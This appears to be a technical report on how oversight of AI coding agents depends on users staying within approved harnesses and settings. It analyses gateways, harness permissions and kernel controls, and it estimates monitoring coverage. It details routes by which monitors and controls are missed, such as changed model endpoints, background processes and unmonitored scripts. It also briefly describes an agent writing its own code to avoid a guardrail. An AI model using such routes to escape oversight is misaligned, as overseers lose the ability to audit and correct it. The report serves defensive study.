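# Oversight of AI agents that users can bypass by changing settings or tools

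## What does it mean for oversight to depend on the user's cooperation?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out. The best-known examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer and call outside services. Companies that give these agents to their staff usually want some oversight, such as a log of what the agent did or a filter that keeps customer records out of its requests. Much of this oversight works only while the user keeps the agent connected to it. A developer who switches the agent to a different model service, runs a model on a laptop or opens another editor may bypass the log and the filter, perhaps without noticing.

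How much it matters that users can bypass oversight depends on how many safeguards they can bypass, how often they switch away from the approved settings or tools, and which safeguards still work when they do. All three depend on where in the system each rule is checked.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent broadly, as any software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The definition deliberately covers a home-made script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial product. Controls tend to come with products, so a home-made script may lack them.

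### One request, from prompt to effect

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The program that receives the request is the harness, the software that sends requests to the model and executes the actions the model chooses. Anthropic explains that in its own product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

OpenAI's harness next assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working directory and the developer's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). It then sends the prompt to a model endpoint, the network address that receives requests for model output. The harness could check a rule between these two steps, before anything leaves the machine.

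Before reaching the model, a prompt may pass through a gateway, a server between the harness and models or tools that can log, filter or refuse requests. In the usual arrangement, as Anthropic describes it, the organisation runs the gateway and holds the model provider's credential, and developers sign in to the gateway rather than holding the credential themselves. The company's network can apply a cruder check called egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a machine or program may contact. The provider can also apply its own rules to the requests it receives. None of these three checks applies to a local model, one whose weights run on hardware the user controls, because the prompt never leaves the computer.

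The model's answer is either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite. As OpenAI notes, a model can only propose commands, and another program has to run them. The harness's decision whether to run a command is therefore an obvious enforcement point, which in this report means a place in a system where software checks a rule and can refuse an action. Claude Code offers several versions of this check. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which Claude Code asks the developer before editing files or running shell commands. In the automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

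The developer can switch between such modes, which is a problem for an employer who wants to enforce one of them. An organisation's administrators can therefore configure a tool through managed settings, which take precedence over the user's own. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code applies them above every other level, except that a stricter value from a lower level still applies for a few security-sensitive keys. Administrators can deliver them from Anthropic's servers or store them on the machine. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* recommends storing them on the machine for managed devices, whose software and settings the organisation controls through device-management software, because the operating system there can stop the user from changing the file. In both cases, the harness reads the settings and acts on them.

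If the harness goes ahead, it may run the command itself or pass the call to a tool server, a program that offers an agent actions or data. Tool servers usually communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Two actions in the same session can therefore fall under different rules.

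The last step is carrying out the action. If the agent edits a local file, the operating system performs the write and can block it. If the agent pushes code to a shared repository or changes a record in a database, the repository or database can accept or reject the change. This second kind of check is called a resource-side control because the system being acted on applies it, whatever tool sent the request. The harness then adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so each of these checks may have to work hundreds of times before the developer reads an answer.

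### Two standards from the 1970s

In 1972 the US Air Force had a similar problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its defences mostly protected the machine and its users from outsiders. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered the harder case of a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what that user may do.

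Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Without the third requirement, nobody can establish that the mechanism works and is never skipped.

Anderson said that if the check has to be suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson applied this requirement to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The design still failed when the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had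 repeatedly broken into it.

By the same reasoning, if requests reach a modern gateway only because the harness sends them there, then the harness and the configuration that names the gateway's address are part of the security apparatus. A configuration file that the user can freely edit is not tamper-proof, so the arrangement fails Anderson's test regardless of how well the filter works.

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its more familiar name, complete mediation. Under this principle, the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and must have a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Their principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless something specifically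 permits it. Mistakes in such a system tend to block legitimate work, so somebody complains, whereas mistakes in a system that lists what to forbid tend to allow access that should be refused and may go unnoticed.

Engineers call a control fail-open if work continues when the control can't be reached, and fail-closed if work stops. Bypassing a gateway by changing the address resembles failing open, because if the new address responds, the developer gets no error message and keeps working.

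Recent work on agents has adopted both standards. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy that checks tool calls and meets all three of Anderson's requirements, provided the deployment has no alternative path. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the same condition, that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Whether this is true depends on the whole installation, and it is easy to misjudge. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system built for agents, withdraws an earlier claim to mediate all of 123 paths. A recount on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. Even the builder of an entire operating system can miscount, so a company with a gateway and several hundred laptops should treat its own figure with caution.

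Rules written into the agent's prompt are among the weakest forms of oversight. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges that they meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

### A perfect filter that users can skip

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. The paper counts 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect, and most of the control placements it analyses check fewer than half of them.

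A better filter does not make up for this. The share of forbidden requests that a control stops is the share that reach it multiplied by the share of those that it recognises. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests in a week, 20 of which break a rule. If 900 of the requests go through the gateway, but only 8 of the 20 forbidden ones do, even a flawless filter will stop only those 8, or 40 per cent of what the company meant to stop.

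In the example, the gateway covered 90 per cent of all requests but a much smaller share of the forbidden ones. This will happen whenever people making forbidden requests are more likely than others to bypass the gateway, and a strict filter gives them a reason to. The gateway's log would still look excellent, since it would show 8 violations and 8 refusals. It would omit the 100 requests that went another way, so the company cannot learn its real coverage from the gateway alone.

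Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make the same distinction between voluntary and enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent can choose to skip the policy check, and enforced if no action can run without going through it. They write that voluntary compliance "should not be mistaken for governance." The distinction, which they apply to the agent, also applies to the person who configures it.

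Kaptein and colleagues are less convincing on where the check should sit. They treat wrapping the tools, instrumenting the agent's software and checking at the model endpoint as engineering choices that make no difference to governance, provided that no action escapes. But users can break that condition, and how they can do so depends on where the check sits. Changing the model address bypasses a check at the endpoint but may leave one around the tools in place, while changing editors may do the opposite. They do concede that enforcement depends on the agent staying inside the governed environment, which they assume rather than prove.

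An optional control can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mistake-prevention features may give just enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but they thought it an error to claim that a system with only such features provides security. The same seems true of a gateway that users can bypass. It will catch a developer who accidentally pastes in a password, or an agent about to delete the wrong directory, and those may be the more likely problems on most days. But it cannot show that nobody in the company sends source code to an unapproved service.

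### Four kinds of user

Whether a control is good enough depends on whom it has to hold against. Four users recur in what follows.

A cooperative user runs the agent only in the approved way. The remaining risk is that the user or the agent makes a mistake, and nearly every control helps reduce that risk.

The second user bypasses a control for convenience or does not know that there is a rule. Canale and Soulis describe an employee who installs an agent to get more done, often unaware that a policy exists, and does not try to hide it. They consider this the most important profile by volume. A similar user is the builder, who openly writes a private agent that has no installer or product name. Both are examples of shadow IT, technology that people use for work without the organisation's approval, or of its newer branch, shadow AI. These users are seldom malicious, so a control that is on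 by default and takes some effort to bypass may be enough for them.

Oversight software on a user's computer will not be enough against a determined user with administrator rights, who can change protected files and stop security software. Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. They say it cannot stop a determined local administrator from evading it, and they exclude such deliberate evasion from their threat model.

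They also leave out personal devices. The fourth user may mean well and simply own the laptop. The organisation has no device-management software on it and no control over the user's home network. Anthropic says Claude Code's managed settings apply to machines where the organisation deploys them or where the user signs in with the organisation's account. A personal machine with a personal account meets neither condition. The only oversight left is whatever the company's own systems check when that machine connects to them.

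In this report, a "non-cooperative user" is anyone who does not keep to the approved way of using an agent, whether for convenience, out of ignorance or on purpose. The term describes behaviour and implies no blame. The same person can be cooperative at the office and non-cooperative at the weekend.

### Ordinary changes, as opposed to attacks

Most writing about agent security concerns attacks. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A software exploit uses a flaw in a program. In each case, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and they can try to fix it.

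The changes discussed here involve no such failure. The first is a new model address. Bolin presents Codex's configurable endpoint as a feature that lets the harness work with any service offering the same interface. Companies also depend on this flexibility to send traffic through a gateway, which Anthropic says gives them central credentials, usage tracking, budgets, audit logs and the freedom to change provider without touching developers' machines. A company can use a gateway only if the harness accepts an address other than the default. Users can then change the address to bypass the gateway, unless something outside the harness fixes it.

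The second change is switching to a local model. This suits people who want to keep code on their own machine, a goal many security departments share. The third is switching to another editor or agent, which developers often do. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's sample of nearly 10,000 developer environments, 43 per cent of which ran two or more AI coding environments.

A vendor cannot close these routes with an update, as it could a software flaw, without removing functions that its customers use, including the one that carries their traffic to the gateway. An organisation that needs to enforce a rule reliably has to restrict the routes by other means or put the check at a point that every route must pass through.

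## Where do agent safeguards sit, and how many can be left by changing the route?

Few agent controls sit at a point that every route passes through. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a testing framework, to measure how much a given control misses. It compares the control's own log with records from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. If an action appears in the kernel's records but never reached the control, it took effect without a check.

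They sort actions into three outcomes. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, even if the control then makes a bad decision about it. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. It counts as bypassed if it takes effect without being checked.

### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

Toyoda and colleagues based their list of 15 paths on how real harnesses carry out actions, and refined it in discussion with two AI models. Some paths stay inside the harness's process, where a tool may compute something in memory or write a file directly. The harness can also start another program, which may keep running after the tool call ends. It can submit a job to a scheduler, which runs it later from a process the harness didn't start. It can open a network connection itself or go through a helper program on the same machine.

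Tool servers add several more routes. The harness can call a tool server over HTTP, through a pipe to a program it has started, or over another local channel, and a tool can call another tool server. The same connection can carry requests that are not tool calls, such as a request to read a document, and a tool server can send requests back to the harness. An agent can also delegate work to a sub-agent. Some harnesses act on the model's text without any tool call, as the coding assistant Aider does when it parses the model's reply.

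These distinctions determine what a control can examine. A harness that requires approval before running a command checks that command. But if the command leaves a program running in the background, that program can act an hour later without further approval.

### What each design should catch

The eight designs range from no control at all to a control in the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues worked out on paper what would happen to each path under each design. The following totals count the entries in their matrix. "Depends" means that the outcome varies with how a company has set up its installation.

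| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same again, with local tool servers routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
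| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Control in the operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gateway in this table sits between the harness and its tool servers. A proxy that handles only model traffic is different, and it goes in the top row of the classification, alongside setups with no control at all. It can strip a password out of a prompt, but it does not check what the agent does next. The top row may be too harsh for some products. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) mentions a system called SafeAgents whose guard sits in the path of the model's response, where it can presumably refuse a proposed action before the harness carries it out.

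An agent's actions can bypass every safeguard design below the kernel by five paths: direct operations by the harness's own process, requests through a local helper program, scheduled jobs, programs left running in the background, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

Harness permissions may cover more direct operations than Toyoda and colleagues claim. They give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples of operations that the permissions miss. But in manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before editing a file, so the harness evidently does check edits. Toyoda and colleagues did not run Claude Code, and their matrix probably understates what permissions cover in products that work this way.

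Adding a gateway to harness permissions leaves the count at five. The paper concludes that combining designs below the kernel gives a company more detail about the same actions but no extra coverage. This is right about the five paths that none of those designs touches, but too strong as a general rule, because blocking direct network access would prevent a path that harness permissions miss. Oddly, the matrix also lists two paths that a gateway alone may check, depending on the set-up, as definite misses when harness permissions are added, although adding one check should not disable another. If a company combined harness permissions with the strictest gateway, and each path got the better of its outcomes under the two designs, the combination would check five paths, prevent one and miss five, and the other four would depend on the set-up.

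The kernel covers 13 paths, but it provides less detail than a gateway. A gateway can read the body of a tool call and see that it requests customer records. A kernel control gets only a file path or server address, without the tool or session responsible, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. It could fairly easily enforce a rule against opening a particular folder, but a rule against sending customer data to a supplier would be much harder to enforce.

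### What the runs measured

To test the matrix, Toyoda and colleagues set up all eight designs on Linux servers and ran the same script of 15 actions through each. Seven of the actions were tool calls, over HTTP or a local pipe. The other eight used other channels to write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials. No language model took part, so differences between the results came from the designs.

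Before each measurement, the software sent an action that the policy had to refuse and went ahead only once the refusal appeared in the control's log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that agents can bypass. A refusal counted only if the kernel sensor found no trace of the forbidden action.

The plain gateway, from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access stopped two more actions. When the testers also routed local tool servers through the gateway, it handled all seven tool calls, but six of the 15 actions were still neither checked nor prevented. Harness permissions plus a gateway did slightly worse on this script. They checked the seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run.

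The kernel control also missed eight actions: all seven tool calls and one network message. Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, which attaches to the kernel at chosen points called hooks, and its hooks did not cover everything a control in that position could reach. Of the seven actions it checked, it blocked one, by killing a process as it started. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they mention trying, so a company whose computers run different kernel versions could not count on installing it everywhere.

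The two setups missed mostly different actions. Harness permissions plus a gateway checked only the tool calls, while ActPlane checked everything except the tool calls and one other action. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, assuming that running them side by side did not change what either one checked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness controls with kernel monitoring, but they did not report a run that combined them.

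The runs tested four of the 15 paths (HTTP tool calls, tool calls through a pipe, direct operations and direct network connections), and the results agreed with the matrix. The other 11 rest on analysis, including the path where a harness launches a command and waits for it to finish, which is much of what a coding agent does. There is also little evidence from a second harness. The Pi harness ran under all eight designs, but OpenClaw ran only behind the plain gateway, where its counts matched Pi's.

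*Where Agent Defenses Fail* also relies on an independent observer to record effects, and its test system shows why counting checkpoints can mislead. The system has a guard that approves or refuses actions, and a sandbox with no network route. When the guard approves a web request that the sandbox would block, the harness sends the request itself, from outside the sandbox. This is intended, but it means an approved request faces one checkpoint instead of two. Refusals are also ambiguous, because the harness can refuse an action before it reaches the sandbox. A company that knew only that a forbidden action had failed would not know whether the sandbox would stop it under a different harness.

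### Leaving a control altogether

In the guardscope runs, actions escaped the safeguards even though nobody was trying to evade oversight, the installation was fixed, and the approved harness was connected as intended. The runs did not test whether a user can leave that setup altogether, so the answer has to be inferred from where each control sits.

Harness permissions and policy engines inside the agent's process are the simplest case. They are part of one program, so they have no effect on another. Kaptein and colleagues describe guardrails built into an agent as self-regulation, which the organisation cannot audit, update or enforce independently of that agent. An agent that can write code might also avoid a guardrail on its email tool by writing its own function for sending email.

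A plain gateway for tool servers works only while the harness sends its tool calls through it, and a newly installed harness must be configured to do so. Blocking direct network access makes the gateway harder to bypass, because the block applies to any harness running in that environment. A kernel control sits on the machine and can apply even to a harness the company does not know about, provided that its rules cover every program and the user stays on that machine and lacks the rights to remove it.

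Toyoda and colleagues classify existing systems by design, which gives a rough idea of how common each design is. Their table has 49 rows but 51 placements, because Microsoft's toolkit appears under three designs. The last column below is inferred from placement.

| Design | Placements | Known from documentation only | What a user would have to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4 | 3 | Nothing |
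| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 14 | 12 | The harness or its tool settings |
| Gateway with direct network access blocked | 2 | 1 | The restricted environment |
| The same, with local tool servers included | 6 | 5 | The restricted environment |
| Harness permissions or sandbox | 7 | 5 | The harness |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 4 | The harness |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 11 | 11 | The agent |
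| Control in the kernel | 2 | 1 | The machine |

Of the 47 placements with some control, 37 (79 per cent) are in designs that a user could leave by switching to another harness or agent, or by reconnecting the tools. Another eight depend on a network block. Those eight may be less secure than they look, because the company's network, not the gateway, provides the block. Three products, agentgateway, Bifrost and LiteLLM, each count as a plain gateway in one configuration and a stricter one in another, so a company that bought one and never set up the block would have the weaker design. Only two placements, ActPlane and a group of isolation platforms related to gVisor, are in the kernel.

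Eight of the 51 placements in these counts are supported by a reported run. Another 42 rest on documentation alone, including every entry for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex and all 11 policy engines. The remaining one, a sandbox for Claude, is marked as verified, although the paper reports no run of it.

The table counts systems, not installations. A gateway that serves 50,000 developers counts the same as an undeployed research prototype, so 79 per cent is not the share of companies whose controls users can leave by changing the route. Who controls the software also varies between placements. If a company hosts an agent on its own server, its staff can't remove a policy engine from that agent, though they may be able to use a different agent for the same work. It is fair to conclude that most of the designs on offer depend on the user not switching to another route, but the number of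 companies that rely on those designs alone is unknown.

### When both gaps apply

A company can lose coverage when its controls miss actions on the approved route and when people use agents outside that route. If *r* is the share of agent use that follows the approved route, *c* is the share of actions on that route that a control checks, and nothing checks agent use outside it, then overall coverage is *r* × *c*.

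Suppose that 70 per cent of agent use follows the approved route, where controls check 7 of every 15 actions, as harness permissions plus a gateway did in the guardscope runs. The controls then check 0.70 × 7/15, or about 33 per cent, of all actions. Moving every user back onto the approved route would raise this only to about 47 per cent. Checking every action on the approved route, with 30 per cent of use still elsewhere, would raise it to 70 per cent. In this example the company would gain more by improving checks on the approved route than by moving users back onto it, but the opposite would be true if the route already had good checks and few users.

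ActPlane also checked 7 of the 15 actions, but it stays with the machine when users change harness. Its coverage remains 47 per cent if everyone who leaves the approved harness keeps working on a machine where ActPlane applies to all programs, and if the new harness acts in much the same way. When three in ten uses take place in another harness, ActPlane therefore covers 14 percentage points more than the other control, which had the same laboratory score. At that level of use, running both would give about 79 per cent coverage if together they checked 14 of 15 actions in the approved harness and ActPlane alone checked 7 of 15 elsewhere.

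None of these figures estimates coverage at a real company. The 70 per cent is an assumption, and Toyoda and colleagues wrote the script to exercise four paths, so its mix of actions doesn't reflect how often agents take each one. A gateway that handles all tool servers would check a much larger share of actions for an agent that works almost entirely through those servers. For a coding agent that mostly runs commands, the share would depend heavily on the launch-and-wait path, which the runs left out. The calculation also gives every action the same weight, so a note written to a scratch folder counts as much as a copied credential.

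Coverage falls further for rules about sequences of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads from a database and then sends an email outside the company. The read is harmless on its own but may be part of a leak when the email follows, so the control needs a record of both steps. If each step has a 7 in 15 chance of being checked, independently of the other, both are checked about 22 per cent of the time on the approved route. If 30 per cent of tasks take place elsewhere, the figure drops to about 15 per cent. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and coverage would be higher for an agent whose actions all go through tool servers. But a company needs higher coverage to enforce rules about sequences than to block single actions.

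### What AI laboratories report about their own agents

AI laboratories have published some figures on how much of their staff's own agent traffic they monitor. These monitors look for misbehaviour rather than block actions, but the figures are among the few that describe real use.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of its main aims was to estimate how much of agents' model use was monitored. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75 to 94 per cent of internal agentic traffic. The estimate applies to the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, which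 OpenAI was already expanding. The range is wide even though the two could read the company's internal code and the monitor's configuration, and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. An ordinary employer with a gateway log would have far less information for such an estimate.

The share of traffic covered by Anthropic's internal monitoring varies widely by type of traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on this monitoring, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) sets out the rates. One monitor, which reads only the model's output, covered all extended-thinking responses (where the model reasons at length before answering) from common agent harnesses and 5 per cent of other extended-thinking responses that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also reads the prompt, covered 25 per cent of impactful tool calls from common coding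 harnesses, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02 per cent of everything else. Averaging these rates into a single figure would require knowing how much traffic falls into each group.

The second monitor's coverage drops steeply outside the common harnesses. When a staff member moves from a common coding harness to a home-made script, the chance that this monitor reads an impactful tool call may fall from one in four to one in 500.

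Sampling still differs from a bypass, because the monitor might select any request in the sample's range, and a long session gives it many chances to do so. If the monitor picked requests independently at a rate of 0.2 per cent, it would read at least one request in about a third of 200-request sessions. One request can also reveal a lot, since a harness typically resends the earlier steps with each new request. That may be why the second monitor saw roughly half of the text from agent harnesses at some point, according to ai.rud.is, although it sampled only a quarter of the impactful tool calls.

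Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal agent use of its frontier models, but gives no percentage. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This suggests that staff can end up outside the protected route by mistake, even at a company that makes both the model and the harness.

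## Do administrator settings still apply when the user opens another editor or agent?

Administrator settings apply only in the harness that reads them. A developer who moves from the terminal to the Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor is still under the company's Claude Code policy, because the same harness runs in both. If the developer opens Codex instead, that policy no longer applies, even on the same laptop and in the same project. Anthropic says that managed settings apply only to Claude Code and don't cover a developer who calls the model from another tool.

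The editor's name therefore doesn't reliably show which rules apply. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), the AI chat in the company's code editors can run Claude Agent, Codex, GitHub Copilot or the open-source agent OpenCode, and users can add dozens of others. Users can switch to an agent with a different administrator policy without changing editors.

### How a policy reaches Claude Code

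Claude Code looks for managed settings in a fixed order. It first checks a server, either Anthropic's or the company's own gateway. It then checks for policies that device-management software delivers through the operating system, followed by a settings file in a system folder. On Windows, its final fallback is a part of the registry, the system's store of settings, that users can edit themselves.

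According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting, and ignores most of what the other sources contain. Suppose a company has put 40 rules on its laptops, and a colleague later uses Anthropic's web console to set how long Claude Code keeps old sessions. Settings from the console outrank those on the laptops, so adding that one setting makes Claude Code ignore most of the 40 rules. It shows no warning, although its status screen lists the source it skipped. A few restrictions still apply, including bans on particular tool servers, because Claude Code reads them from every source under an administrator's control. Administrators can also set Claude Code to combine the sources.

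Developers keep some choices even when a policy is in force. The model an administrator sets is only a default, so a developer can pick another for a session unless the administrator restricts the choice. Developers can also add to the lists of permitted actions and tool servers, unless the administrator turns on a separate setting that limits Claude Code to the company's entries.

Administrators can easily turn on the lock for tool servers without supplying the list of approved servers it depends on. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) corrects a sample company policy from its own first version that made this mistake. A policy copied from that sample would have looked strict, but Claude Code would have admitted every tool server the company hadn't specifically banned. The sample also gave an invalid value for marketplaces, the catalogues from which users install plugins.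 Newer versions of Claude Code respond by blocking every marketplace, while older versions ignore the setting and block none.

### When the policy does not arrive

A policy on a server takes effect only after it reaches the laptop. Claude Code requests the policy at startup and then every hour. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the response. In any other launch without a saved copy of the policy, it opens the session while the request continues, so the agent can briefly work without the company's restrictions.

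If the request fails on a machine that has never received the policy, Claude Code normally runs without it and shows a warning in interactive sessions. Any policy stored on the device still applies. If the machine has received the policy before, Claude Code uses its saved copy. A user can edit that copy, but the changes last only until the next successful request. Claude Code also doesn't use saved network addresses or credentials until the server confirms them, so a tampered copy can't redirect the request that would correct it.

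The default is therefore fail-open. Administrators can make startup fail-closed, so that Claude Code exits unless it has just fetched the policy. They can also put this setting on the device to cover the first launch. Anthropic can impose a similar requirement on sessions that use a company login. The drawback is that a network fault between the office and Anthropic's servers can stop every developer from starting the tool.

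Fail-closed startup is also limited to sessions that request server settings. A session that doesn't qualify to request them starts without waiting, and pointing the tool at another model address is one way to make a session ineligible. With Anthropic's own gateway software, by contrast, a developer who has signed in through the gateway generally can't start a session if it is unreachable, but a session already under way continues if an hourly refresh fails.

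A policy can also arrive with mistakes in it, and whether a mistake loosens or tightens the rules depends on the setting. Soldani compiled a table of these cases from Anthropic's documentation:

| What is wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The policy file is malformed | Refuses to start |
| The operating system refuses to let Claude Code read the file, and no other administrator source supplies a policy | Starts without the file's rules |
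| The list of permitted tool servers is invalid | Admits no server that a user adds |
| The list of banned tool servers is wholly invalid | Bans nothing |
| The minimum version number is invalid | Enforces no minimum |

Soldani concludes that a control that must survive a typing mistake should list what is permitted. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. In the second row, an administrator who tries to protect the policy by making the file unreadable to ordinary users disables it instead, and only a diagnostic message records the failure.

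Checking that a policy is in force also takes some cooperation from users. Anthropic advises administrators to have a user restart Claude Code and run a diagnostic that reports whether the settings loaded. An administrator who can't run that diagnostic remotely has to rely on the people the policy is meant to restrict.

### Why Anthropic prefers settings on the device

Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The server supplies the rules, but a program on the user's computer applies them. On an unmanaged device, a user can bypass the rules without administrator rights.

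Settings installed on a managed device are stronger than settings Claude Code has to fetch, because the operating system protects them from ordinary users and they are already in place when Claude Code starts, so a failed request can't leave them missing. Device-management software can also reinstall the policy on a schedule, which limits how long a local administrator's edit lasts.

By Anderson's standard, storing the policy on the device makes it harder to tamper with but doesn't ensure that every action is checked, because a developer can still open Cursor.

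Server-delivered settings can also depend on the user's approval. Some settings make Claude Code run commands on the developer's machine, such as an audit script that starts after every file edit. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows these settings to the developer and waits for approval. If the developer refuses, the program exits. If an interactive session can't display the request, it continues with the last settings the developer approved. This makes it harder for someone who takes over the company's console to run code on every laptop unnoticed, but it also means that a new audit script may not start on every laptop right away.

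### Two kinds of control in Gemini CLI

One of the two mechanisms Google offers administrators of Gemini CLI is a system settings file on the machine. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* describes this file as overriding user and project settings. That is true of settings with a single value, but Gemini CLI merges lists, so a user can add a tool server under a new name unless the administrator has also set a list of permitted servers.

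Google acknowledges in the August 2026 version of the guide that a user could make Gemini CLI read a different settings file, so Google's earlier warning that these settings are not a foolproof boundary still applies. Google suggests starting the program through a small script that fixes the settings file's location. It says in one place that the script ensures the company's settings always load, and in another that the script makes them significantly harder to bypass. The weaker claim is the right one, because the script affects only sessions started through it.

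The other mechanism is a set of admin controls in a management console. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* says users cannot override these locally, unlike system settings, which a user with enough privileges can modify. Unless an administrator changes the defaults, users can't install extensions, connect tool servers or enter the mode in which the agent acts without asking for confirmation.

The promise is narrower than it sounds because, as Google describes it, the client (the program on the user's machine) applies the rules for tool servers. This looks much like Anthropic's server-managed settings, which Anthropic describes in far less reassuring terms. Google doesn't explain there whether Gemini CLI starts or stops when it can't retrieve the controls, so an administrator would need to test that before relying on them.

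### Rules in project files

Many teams also write rules into files inside each project, partly because several tools read such files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) compares what six harnesses can enforce through these files. Claude Code and Cursor offer hooks, which run the company's own check before the harness acts. The comparison lists no enforcement through these files for Codex, GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Windsurf or Aider. A rule that blocks a command in Cursor may therefore be only advice to the model in Copilot.

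The comparison shows that tools sharing a project file don't necessarily enforce its rules the same way, so a team that tests a rule in one harness learns little about whether the others enforce it. It should not be read as a ranking of the products' security, because it leaves out administrator policies and the sandbox around Codex's shell tool.

### What stays behind after a switch

Permission rules are the most obvious protection lost when the user switches agents. Soldani's sample policy forbids Claude Code from reading files that commonly hold passwords, login keys and cloud credentials. Another agent running under the same user account can normally open those files, because the restriction exists only in Claude Code's settings. The user may not know that Claude Code was blocked from reading them.

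Tool servers have the same problem. Canale and Soulis list the separate configuration files where Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor record their tool servers. If an administrator bans a server in Claude Code, Codex can still connect to it. A company that withdraws approval from a server has to do so in each harness separately, so it needs to know which harnesses its staff have installed.

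Claude Code's logs also don't cover work done in another agent. Claude Code can export a record of permission decisions, tool-server connections and plugin loads, which Soldani recommends as evidence for auditors. But if a developer spends an afternoon in Cursor, auditors can't tell from that record whether the developer was using another agent or none at all.

Anthropic says that Claude Code reads the same managed settings in the terminal, the VS Code and JetBrains extensions, the Code tab of its desktop app, and sessions that other software starts through the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code. A company can therefore let staff choose their editor and keep one policy by requiring them to use Claude Code. This won't work for assistants whose rules depend on the editor. JetBrains reports that 39 per cent of GitHub Copilot's users run it in JetBrains editors, among other places,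 so an administrator needs to confirm that any Copilot restriction works in each editor that staff use.

### Gaps within one vendor's products

A policy can stop applying to staff even if they use only Anthropic's products. The table below shows which policies each kind of session can receive. "Server" means the settings from Anthropic's web console, and "device" means those on the user's own computer.

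| Kind of session | Server | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, an editor extension or the desktop app's Code tab | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud session that Anthropic hosts | Yes | No |
| Claude Tag, whose sessions run in the cloud | No | No |
| Cowork on the user's computer | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine on that computer | No | No |
| Remote Cowork session | No | No |

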